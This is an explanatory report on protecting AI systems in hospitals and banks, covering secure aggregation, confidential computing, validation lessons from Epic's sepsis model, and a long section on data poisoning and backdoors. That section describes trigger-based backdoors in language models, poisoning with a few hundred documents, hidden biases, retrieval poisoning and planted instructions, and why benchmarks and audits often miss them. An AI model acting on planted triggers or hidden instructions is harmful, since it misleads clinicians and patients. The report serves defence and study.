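Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server, which needs only their sum. Suppose three banks have the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one bank adds to its value and the other subtracts.

| | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 4 | +20 (with B), +6 (with C) | 30 |
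| Bank B | 7 | −20 (with A), +11 (with C) | −2 |
| Bank C | 1 | −6 (with A), −11 (with B) | −16 |
| **Sum** | **12** | **0** | **12** |

The server receives 30, −2 and −16. It can learn nothing useful about any one bank from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct total of 12. A real system masks every weight in the model with very large random numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so even the size of a masked value reveals nothing. For a weighted average, each bank multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it.

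If bank C loses its connection, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel, and the server gets 28 instead of 11. Practical systems therefore let the remaining banks recover the missing masks.

The protection also depends on the number of participants. With only two banks, each can always work out the other's value by subtracting its own from the total. With three, A and C could share their values with each other and calculate that B's value is 12 − 4 − 1 = 7.

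The extra computing time seems manageable. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), most of the federated methods took about 22–38% longer than pooled training. A version with secure aggregation was 7% faster than pooled training, but only in a simulation on local machines, and the gain came from rounding the numbers it sent.

### What the updates can reveal

An update can reveal a patient's whole record if it comes from that patient alone. A very simple predictor might multiply a patient's temperature by a weight and add a constant. A standard training step on one patient changes the constant by some amount and the weight by that amount times the temperature. If the constant changes by 0.8 and the weight by 31.2, the patient's temperature was 31.2 / 0.8 = 39°C. Updates that combine many patients and many training steps are much harder to reverse, but they can still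 reveal information about patients. In many language models, for example, certain weights change mainly when a particular word appears in the training text. If the weights for the name of a rare disease change, the hospital probably has a patient with that disease.

Shi and colleagues warn that shared models may leak data indirectly, even though the records stay local. Researchers don't always guard against this. *Privacy-Preserving Hybrid GA–LSTM Ensemble for Typhoid Detection Using Optimised Clinical Feature Selection* uses federated averaging but acknowledges that the method offers no formal protection against such leakage. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* cites research which found that most healthcare deployments lack threat modelling or cryptographic protection.

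Secure aggregation stops the server from linking an update to a hospital, but a rare disease still affects the sum, and the finished model may still memorise records. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change a model, addresses both problems but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A hospital group should protect its updates as carefully as its finished weights.

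### Faulty and dishonest participants

Suppose bank C sends 100 instead of 1, either because it mixed up its units or because it wants to ruin the model. The average jumps from 4 to 37. If the server's operator can see the individual updates, 4, 7 and 100, it can ask C for an explanation or use the middle value, 7, instead of the average.

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of 111. Its operator may suspect that something is wrong but can't tell which bank caused it, and can't find the median without the separate numbers. The masks that protect an honest bank's customers also hide a bad update. A bank can gain further influence over the average by exaggerating how many records it has.

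There are several partial remedies:

- Every participant can test the shared model on its own held-out records after each round, and the server can keep earlier versions to go back to. This reveals damage but not who did it.
- The server can require a cryptographic proof that each update lies within an agreed range, without seeing the update. A careful attacker would then send 9 instead of 100.
- The server can add up the updates in small groups, which narrows the search for a bad one but gives each participant less privacy.
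- The institutions can do the averaging inside confidential hardware, where a program checks each update but the server's operator can't read it.

Honest mistakes are also harder to find when nobody can look at all the data together. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes a processing error that fed sideways X-rays to a model. Every accuracy measure fell, but the software raised no error. The team now automatically tests the processing steps of each example application whenever someone changes it.

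A participant can also break the rules without sending a bad update. If a hospital's ethics approval expires halfway through a study, its computer may keep training, which Zhang and colleagues point out is unauthorised processing even though no record has left the hospital. Their platform checks permissions while training runs and refuses access if it can't confirm them. Such controls are unusual, and in an earlier review of 89 healthcare methods, members of the same team found that 87 did not even verify the identity of the participating computers.

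### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a processor is working on them, so a cloud provider's administrator could read them in the machine's memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain the three ways confidential computing aims to prevent this on current AI servers.

The processor sets aside isolated memory that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read or secretly alter. It encrypts this memory with keys they never have, so data in use are decrypted only inside the chip. On recent systems, the protected area extends to the AI chips, and the hardware encrypts the links between them.

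The third part is attestation, the hardware's signed proof of what it is running. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital group releases the key that decrypts its notes only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the program it approved.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If the approved program writes patients' names into a log, confidential hardware will not stop it. The notes also leave the hospital, so the group needs the same legal permission as for any other transfer.

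### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid compared the same machine with the protection on and off, using NVIDIA's B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured an older chip.

| Task | Chip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text on four or eight chips, well-tuned software | B200 | 1.5–3% |
| Generating short answers on eight chips | B200 | about 14% |
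| Generating text on one chip, standard software | B200 | 34–39% |
| Training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% |
| Training on eight chips with less precise (8-bit) numbers | B200 | 24% |
| Answering requests on one chip | H100 | 21–30% longer delays |

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between chips, since the calculations are hardly affected. The large slowdown on one B200 was a software problem, and it fell below 1% on a similar setup after the researchers applied fixes that are not yet standard. The hospital's summariser reads long records and writes short summaries, so if it runs on several chips, its slowdown may be closer to 14% than to 3%.

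The cost of the protection looks modest for training. If a server costs $25 an hour and a training run takes 100 hours, a 13% slowdown adds $325. But Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in low figures. They also did not measure training across several machines, where the protection blocks a fast route for data.

### Known hardware weaknesses

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security for granted. Confidential hardware has four known classes of weakness:

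- **Side channels.** Timing, power use or patterns of memory access can reveal something about encrypted data. NVIDIA disables precise timing and profiling tools in confidential mode for this reason, which also makes slow programs harder to diagnose.
- **Physical tampering.** Someone who can open the server may be able to interfere with its memory. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems.
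- **Flaws in the chip or its built-in software.** The manufacturer can fix some of these with updates, but the customer has to check that the operator installed them.
- **Stolen signing keys.** An attacker who has one can forge an attestation, and the hospital would then send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. The TEE.fail researchers obtained such keys in some cases.

Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or another customer on the same machine, but less well against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, so the hospital group should still choose an operator with good physical security. The hardware also does not protect availability, since the operator can switch it off.

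### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Live trials of federated learning are rare. Zhang and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of healthcare studies involved a real deployment.

Ding and colleagues trained a model to outline organs on 310 scans of children with cancer. They scored its outlines from 0 to 1 by how well they overlapped with the reference outlines. Zhang and colleagues tested their access rules live at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but measured accuracy in a simulation with blood tests from 25 centres. In finance, the payments network Swift (2025) and 13 banks trained a fraud model on ten million artificial transactions.

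| Trial | Institutions | Against local training | Against pooled training | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 2, live | Overlap 0.003–0.007 higher across both hospitals | No comparison | Patients from a third hospital |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 live for access rules; 25 simulated for accuracy | Significantly better | Comparable | Accuracy on the live network |
| Swift | 13 banks, test environment | Twice as effective at finding known frauds | No comparison | Real transactions |

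The federated model in Ding and colleagues' trial had only a tiny average gain, but it did about as well as the local model at both hospitals, while each hospital's own model did worse on the other's patients. In 16 patients with one kidney, the federated model outlined a nonexistent second kidney twice, compared with three times for the Utrecht model and ten for the Heidelberg model. It also missed a real left kidney on three scans, so doctors would still have to check its outlines.

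Swift's result is the least informative of the three. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a model can find more fraud just by flagging more payments. Artificial fraud may also be easier to learn than real fraud. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

On a larger scale, four US cancer centres, including Fred Hutch, are testing models on de-identified records through the Cancer AI Alliance (Fred Hutch, 2026). The alliance started with eight projects and data on more than a million patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research*.

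Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review with 8,149 comparisons. Pooled training did better than federated training in 78% of those that used measures such as accuracy, which depend on the model's cutoff between yes and no. On ranking measures such as the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, pooled training did better in only 51%. This suggests that each hospital should set its own alert threshold for a shared predictor. When both methods were good enough for clinical use, the typical gap was 0.7–1.5 percentage points. Federated models beat local ones on accuracy in 83% of comparisons.

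The benefit of federated training depends heavily on how much data an institution already has. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, studied 21 Brazilian hospitals and found substantial gains mainly in those with fewer than 500 patients. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) used records from three institutions and found that federated training performed nearly as well as pooled training, but not substantively better than training on all of a site's own data.

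Banks may have more to gain, because even a large bank can lack examples of a new type of fraud. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), banks whose data contained mainly one type of fraud became good at detecting another type after federated training.

### Choosing among pooling, federation and confidential hardware

A project team can work through these options in order and stop at the first that fits:

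1. If a model trained on the institution's own records is good enough, use it. None of the other options is as simple.
2. If the law and the contracts allow pooling, and every participant trusts one host, pool the records in that host's secure environment. This usually gives the best accuracy, and people can inspect all the data for mistakes.
3. If the records may move but the participants don't trust the host's staff, pool them on confidential hardware.
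4. If the records may not move, use federated learning. Add secure aggregation if the participants don't want the server to see their updates, and have every site test each new version of the model.
5. If the participants also worry about bad updates from each other, do the averaging on confidential hardware, with a program that checks each update first.

The hospital group has a million notes, so it may well need only the first option. The clinic in Dublin probably has too few patients for that option, and it would need the fourth if its records can't leave Ireland. The bank should try the second before paying for anything more elaborate, because Singapore's banks have shown that competitors can sometimes agree to pool data.

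## Keeping tampered data and models out

A hospital group that trains on its own million notes doesn't have to trust another hospital, but it still depends on things outsiders made. The summariser starts from a language model that someone else trained on public text, and the engineers install free software packages. The notes come from hundreds of staff and include letters from other clinics. Anyone who tampers with one of these can change what the finished system does without logging in to the secure environment.

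### Where tampered material gets in

Public text is the hardest source to control because strangers can write on many web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the usual quality filters. The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. That is low, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067%). Planted comments shifted models' preferences between rival companies, although the larger models kept less than 15% of the effect after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

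Attackers corrupt fraud and credit models mainly through labelled records. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes attackers reversing the labels that show whether selected old loans defaulted, so that a credit model approves risky applicants. They can also add fraudulent transactions that look harmless, much as a gang might run payments through its own shop and never dispute them.

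Retrieved documents affect a model's output without any training. If the summariser looks up drug guidelines, it may repeat a false one as soon as someone adds it to the library. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack in which five planted documents per question misled a retrieval system more than 90% of the time. A document can also contain hidden instructions, which *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes as a more pressing danger than poisoning for many systems already in use.

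Downloaded models are a particular concern for hospitals. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that privacy rules often lead hospitals to use open models they can run themselves. Anyone can alter an open model and publish the altered copy on a site like Hugging Face.

A malicious software package can compromise the machine it is installed on as well as the model. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for training models. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux got the malicious package instead of the real component. It collected files from their machines and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. An internal mirror of approved packages would have kept it out, but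 a firewall that blocked web traffic while allowing address lookups might not have stopped the theft.

### How a backdoor works

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and routine monitoring will probably detect this. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on one subject or for one group of people. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on an image.

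Suppose someone adds a few hundred records of fraudulent payments to the bank's training data, each with an unusual reference code and the label "genuine". The model learns to associate the code with genuine payments, as it would any other pattern. It scores all other payments normally, so it passes the bank's tests, and the criminals can use the code on fraudulent payments whenever they like.

A backdoor trigger can look like ordinary text. *SCOUT* (2025) tested triggers that made sense in a medical text, including one that pushed a model towards diagnosing hypertension and another that steered its referrals. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that read health records, using the prediction of patient deaths as its example.

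### The Nature Medicine study

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these 60 topics came up more than 14 million times in The Pile.

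The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes seven language models trained from scratch, one on clean data and six on data poisoned with false medical articles that researchers had generated with an AI model. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the poisoned data. Each model completed prompts such as a condition's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and people reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for harmful content. The poisoned models produced more harmful content than the clean one, even on medical topics the researchers had not targeted.

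The researchers then looked for the smallest share of false vaccine claims in the training data that would still affect a model's answers. When the claims made up 0.01% of tokens, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, and at 0.001%, more than 7% did. The 0.001% share also significantly increased harmful answers in a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports the increase as 4.8%.

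A 0.001% share of 100 billion tokens is one million tokens, which the team reached with about 2,000 articles of roughly 500 tokens each. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, the same share would be 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles, which the team thought an attacker could generate for less than $100.

An attacker would also have to get the articles past the developer's filters, a step the researchers skipped by putting them straight into the training data. If web comments succeed at the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, 40,000 successes would take about 30 million attempts. Whole web pages under the attacker's control might succeed more often.

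Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models matched the clean one on these tests, including three sets of medical exam and research questions called MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA. Multiple-choice questions rarely cover the exact topic an attacker picked. Models this small also probably score not far above guessing on such exams, which would leave little room for a drop. Medical models in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also kept their benchmark scores after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with poisoned examples.

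Three common remedies made no significant difference: telling the model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. According to the supplement, the models tested had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an assistant that had been.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

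Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch harmful answers after the model has written them. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts, each stored as two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". Their graph held 416,302 relationships among 21,706 concepts. A language model breaks each answer into statements of this form, and a program looks for a match in the graph and flags the passage if it finds none.

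In tests, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 78.1%, because it also flagged many harmless passages. Together, these figures imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. The check would have caught 657 of those and wrongly flagged 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%.

Harmful passages would be much rarer on a ward. If 70 of every 1,000 passages were harmful, the same error rates would give 64 correct alarms and about 525 false ones. Doctors would soon start ignoring the alarms, so the check is better suited to testing a model before release than to monitoring every summary.

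NYU Langone, where the team works, describes the check as fast enough for near-real-time use on consumer-grade hardware. But the tested version sent text to GPT-4 to extract the statements, so a closed hospital system would need a local substitute. The graph also can't confirm facts about an individual. It may include that penicillin treats pneumonia, but not that this patient is allergic to it. The graph must also be trustworthy. A program built this one from published medical papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt such graphs with machine-written text in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

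### Earlier work on medical models

Two studies from 2024 had already shown that medical models were easy to manipulate. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) trained a small biomedical model on 65,000 de-identified breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They then used poisoned examples to make it recommend mesna, which is not a painkiller, instead of Tylenol, the correct answer. Its answers scored almost the same as a clean model's on standard measures of text quality. The researchers counted how often the planted words appeared, which shows that the manipulation worked but not how many patients it might harm.

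They also tried changing the weights directly, without any training data, which made the text noticeably less fluent. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a similar method without reducing the model's general language performance. By changing about 1.1% of the model's weights, they planted false facts and tested 1,025 of them. The model repeated the errors even when they reworded the question. This attack requires write access to the weights, so it is mainly a threat to downloaded models and poorly protected model files.

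### A share of the data or a fixed number of documents

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model even when the rest of its training data is clean. Developers used to assume that adding clean data would dilute the poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor took hold with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

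They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hospital group will do. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted targeted behaviour with only 10 training examples.

Other attacks depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses ordinary-looking short answers to give models a hidden bias in favor of a country, politician or religion. In tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

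The trigger probably explains much of the difference. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned records, adding any number of clean records gives the model no counterexamples to what it learned about that phrase. A general bias has no trigger, so every clean example helps counteract it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told one model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, 72% of the model's answers to prompts that mentioned Michael were in German. Their explanation is that the contrast with the clean lists let the model learn that the name was the trigger. The effect still needed a minimum number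 of poisoned examples.

A large dataset therefore doesn't protect against backdoors. Training a test model on a suspicious batch alone can also wrongly suggest that the batch is safe, because it may be harmless until it is combined with the rest of the data.

### What carries over to a hospital's closed records

Outsiders can't add text to the hospital group's notes, so the web attacks studied by Alber and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues threaten the language model the group downloads, not the records it trains on. The 0.001% figure also doesn't apply to the group's own training, because it comes from training a model from scratch on general text.

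The results on fine-tuning are more relevant. If 250 notes were enough, they would make up 0.025% of the group's million notes, and a doctor who writes 15 notes a day would produce that many in 17 working days. The number needed might be very different for real clinical notes, and different again for the deterioration predictor, which learns from coded measurements instead of text.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, regard insiders with routine access as the most feasible threat. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care, data analysts and research coordinators, none of whom would need special system privileges to carry out an attack. They estimate that many such attacks would go unnoticed for six to twelve months. The attack scenarios are hypothetical and the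 detection times are the researchers' own estimates, so the paper can help identify where to look for attacks, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

The other likely source of tampered data is a compromised feed. An intruder who controls the system that sends laboratory results can alter thousands of records without knowing anything about the AI project.

### The evidence from finance

Published tests on financial models are few and simple. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut an insurance fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. An insurer would probably notice a drop that large, so the result is little evidence of what a careful attack that hides one kind of fraud could do.

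*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tested logistic regression, a simple type of model that many lenders use for credit scoring, but its financial dataset was 1,250 records for predicting whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall. Neither study tested a bank's fraud or credit model. Criminals create some of the transactions that banks' models learn from, so banks have good reason to worry, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many poisoned payments an attack would need.

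### Defences, from first receipt to recovery

The hospital group should start by recording where its data and models came from. Goh and colleagues recommend documenting the source systems and dates of clinical notes, how the developers selected them, and which filters they applied. For a downloaded model, the record should show who trained it and who changed it afterwards. If a laboratory feed later turns out to be corrupt, the group can identify every model trained on it. Provenance records don't reveal a false note written by an authorised doctor, because the recorded origin is correct.

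Next, the group should record a hash for each file it accepts. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. The group should recalculate the hashes before every training run and stop if one has changed. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. Neither helps if the file was already bad when the group hashed it or the publisher signed it. The group should also list signatures in its encryption inventory.

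A model file saved in Python's traditional pickle format can execute hidden commands as soon as someone opens it. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them, so the group should insist on it and refuse models that need their own program code to load. Safetensors doesn't protect against tampered weights, however, so a model with false facts edited into it would still load normally.

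The group can then scan what it received. Ordinary security scanners look for known malware and vulnerable packages, but may miss a new attack. For text, *SCOUT* looks for individual words that influence the model's output unusually strongly, and its developers report that it found their medical triggers. Scans work less well when the poison is spread thinly across many normal-looking examples. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the training data, including a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and another that rewrote every answer. None reliably removed the poison, although some of the filters stopped more conventional attacks.

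The group can test the new model on a held-out set of trusted data. The set might be 2,000 records that two clinicians have checked by hand, kept where the project's engineers can't edit them. The bank needs to choose its set differently, because it normally labels a payment as fraud only after a customer complains. Its investigators could examine a random sample of undisputed payments and might find the gang's shop that way. A trusted set can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it won't expose a backdoor unless some of its records contain the trigger.

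Tests for targeted failures look for errors that don't show up in average scores. The group can run the old and new models on the same patients and have clinicians review the cases where they disagree most. It can compare error rates by ward, age group and diagnosis. It can also insert drug names, hospital names and common phrases into a record and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several different models in a similar way, but nobody has validated their scheme in a hospital.

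No team can test every possible trigger. Trying each word from a 50,000-word vocabulary in 100 notes takes 5 million runs, and trying every pair of words in the same notes takes about 125 billion. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of finished models sometimes detected the attack but did worse when it activated only in response to a trigger. A clean test or audit therefore makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

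Further training may not remove a problem that a test finds, so the group needs a clean copy to return to. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. In one test in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), such training lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Goh and colleagues also warn that standard safety training may leave a backdoor in place.

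The clean copy should include the training data, the original downloaded model, the software versions and the finished weights, so that the group can retrain without the bad records. It also has to predate the attack. If the group retrains every three months and an attack goes unnoticed for a year, the last four versions may all be affected, so the group should keep at least five versions. Even the oldest could be compromised if the attack started earlier, and the wards may need to work without the model while the group checks.

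## Finding errors that no attacker caused

The hospital group's trusted test records and saved model versions are also useful against honest mistakes. Such mistakes can happen at any stage, from labeling the training data to launching new software, and each kind leaves different signs.

### Where errors arise

| Error | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The bank labels a fraud as genuine because the customer never noticed it | Experts who re-read a sample of records disagree with the labels |
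| Information that will be missing in use | The predictor learns from transfers to intensive care, which happen after a doctor has spotted the problem | Results look superb in testing and poor on the ward |
| Coding and unit mistakes | One ward records temperature in Fahrenheit and the rest use Celsius | Impossible values, with errors concentrated at one site |
| Use outside the intended purpose | A children's ward adopts a predictor that learned from adults | The overall average barely moves, but the new group has many errors |
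| A changed data feed | The laboratory renames a test, so its result arrives blank | Missing values or scores jump on a particular day |
| Drift | Customers start to shop in new ways | Accuracy declines over weeks or months |
| A faulty software release | One server still runs last year's version | The same input gets different answers on different machines |

Ordinary tests often miss the first two errors, because the test records usually have the same flaw as the training records. Statisticians call the second error leakage, meaning that the training data contain clues the model won't have when its prediction would be useful. The term doesn't refer to a breach of confidentiality here.

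For several of the other causes, the best clue is when the predictor's errors began. If they began at two o'clock on a Tuesday, engineers can look up what changed then, provided somebody recorded it. Drift rarely has such a clear start.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and is often fatal. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

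Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on about 38,000 of their own hospital's admissions, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of admissions but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians had already treated many of those with sepsis in good time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

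Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition of sepsis but thought it too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

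*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, measured how much the model depended on what clinicians already suspected. The researchers scored the model three times on 77,582 admissions, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
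|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these admissions, so a flagged patient in the last row was no more likely to have it than anyone else. The second row still overstates the model's performance, because treatment began before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Part of the fall in performance may simply be because the model has less information about a patient early in a stay.

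These results come from one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model as a whole have found AUCs from 0.47, the lowest figure in the table, to 0.83. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if it prompts staff to act. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes.

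### What followed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. The labels follow an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, an Epic spokesperson said that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

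The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80–0.90, so it depends much less on clinicians' suspicions.

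It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The model performed worse at the two sites that treat the most complex patients, which is consistent with the earlier nine-hospital research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients became ill in their first hour without a blood count, and the model can't score such patients reliably.

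The study's own sepsis labels are incomplete because its definition requires a culture and antibiotics, which leaves out untreated patients. The study also was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after its successor came out. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered outside studies of five Epic models, including one that predicts deterioration. The models scored lower, and much less consistently, in these studies than in Epic's own reports. A hospital that buys or builds a predictor therefore needs to test it on its own patients, and Wong and colleagues cite evidence that many hospitals do not.

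### Validation for a bank and for a ward

Banks have a well-developed routine for this kind of testing. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators divide validation into three parts in SR 26-2, their voluntary guidance on bank models. None of the three is specific to finance, so a hospital can use the same routine.

| Part | The bank's fraud model | The deterioration predictor |
|---|---|---|
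| **Conceptual soundness:** do the design, data and assumptions make sense? | Are undisputed payments really genuine? Would a simpler model do nearly as well? | Does any input exist only because a clinician has already noticed the problem? Do doctors agree with the labels? |
| **Outcomes analysis:** do the outputs match what happened? | Compare last quarter's scores with confirmed fraud, by type of payment | Compare scores with which patients deteriorated, counting only alerts that came before treatment |
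| **Ongoing monitoring:** does the model still work as conditions change? | Track missed fraud and wrongly declined cards every week | Track missed cases and false alarms every month, by ward |

The first part, which involves reading documents and questioning people, could have exposed the weaknesses in Epic's labels before any hospital used the model. If a model is too complex to judge from theory, the regulators suggest measuring which inputs drive its answers or comparing it with other models.

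If the hospital group splits its notes at random, some patients will have notes in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by recognising those patients. Keeping all of a patient's notes in the same set is safer. The group should also test on a later period than it trained on, for example by training on 2023 and 2024 and testing on 2025, because the model will always be used on patients who arrive after its training ends.

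The group should set its limits before it sees the results. If the predictor misses more cases than the limit allows, the group can rebuild the model or recalibrate it so that a score of 20% again means that 20 in 100 such patients deteriorate. The regulators accept that an organisation may start using a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. In that case, users should know the model's limitations, and the organisation might restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Extending a model to a new purpose, such as use on a children's ward, calls for further analysis.

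All three parts depend on effective challenge, the independent expert criticism that SR 26-2 calls for. For the predictor, that expertise probably has to come from both a statistician and a ward doctor. Reviewers will find it hard to stay independent if their bonuses depend on the launch date. They also need standing, because a junior analyst who finds leakage a week before launch may be expert and independent but unable to stop the launch. The regulators care more about the rigour of the review than the reviewers' place in the organisation, so a small hospital could borrow reviewers from another department or a university.

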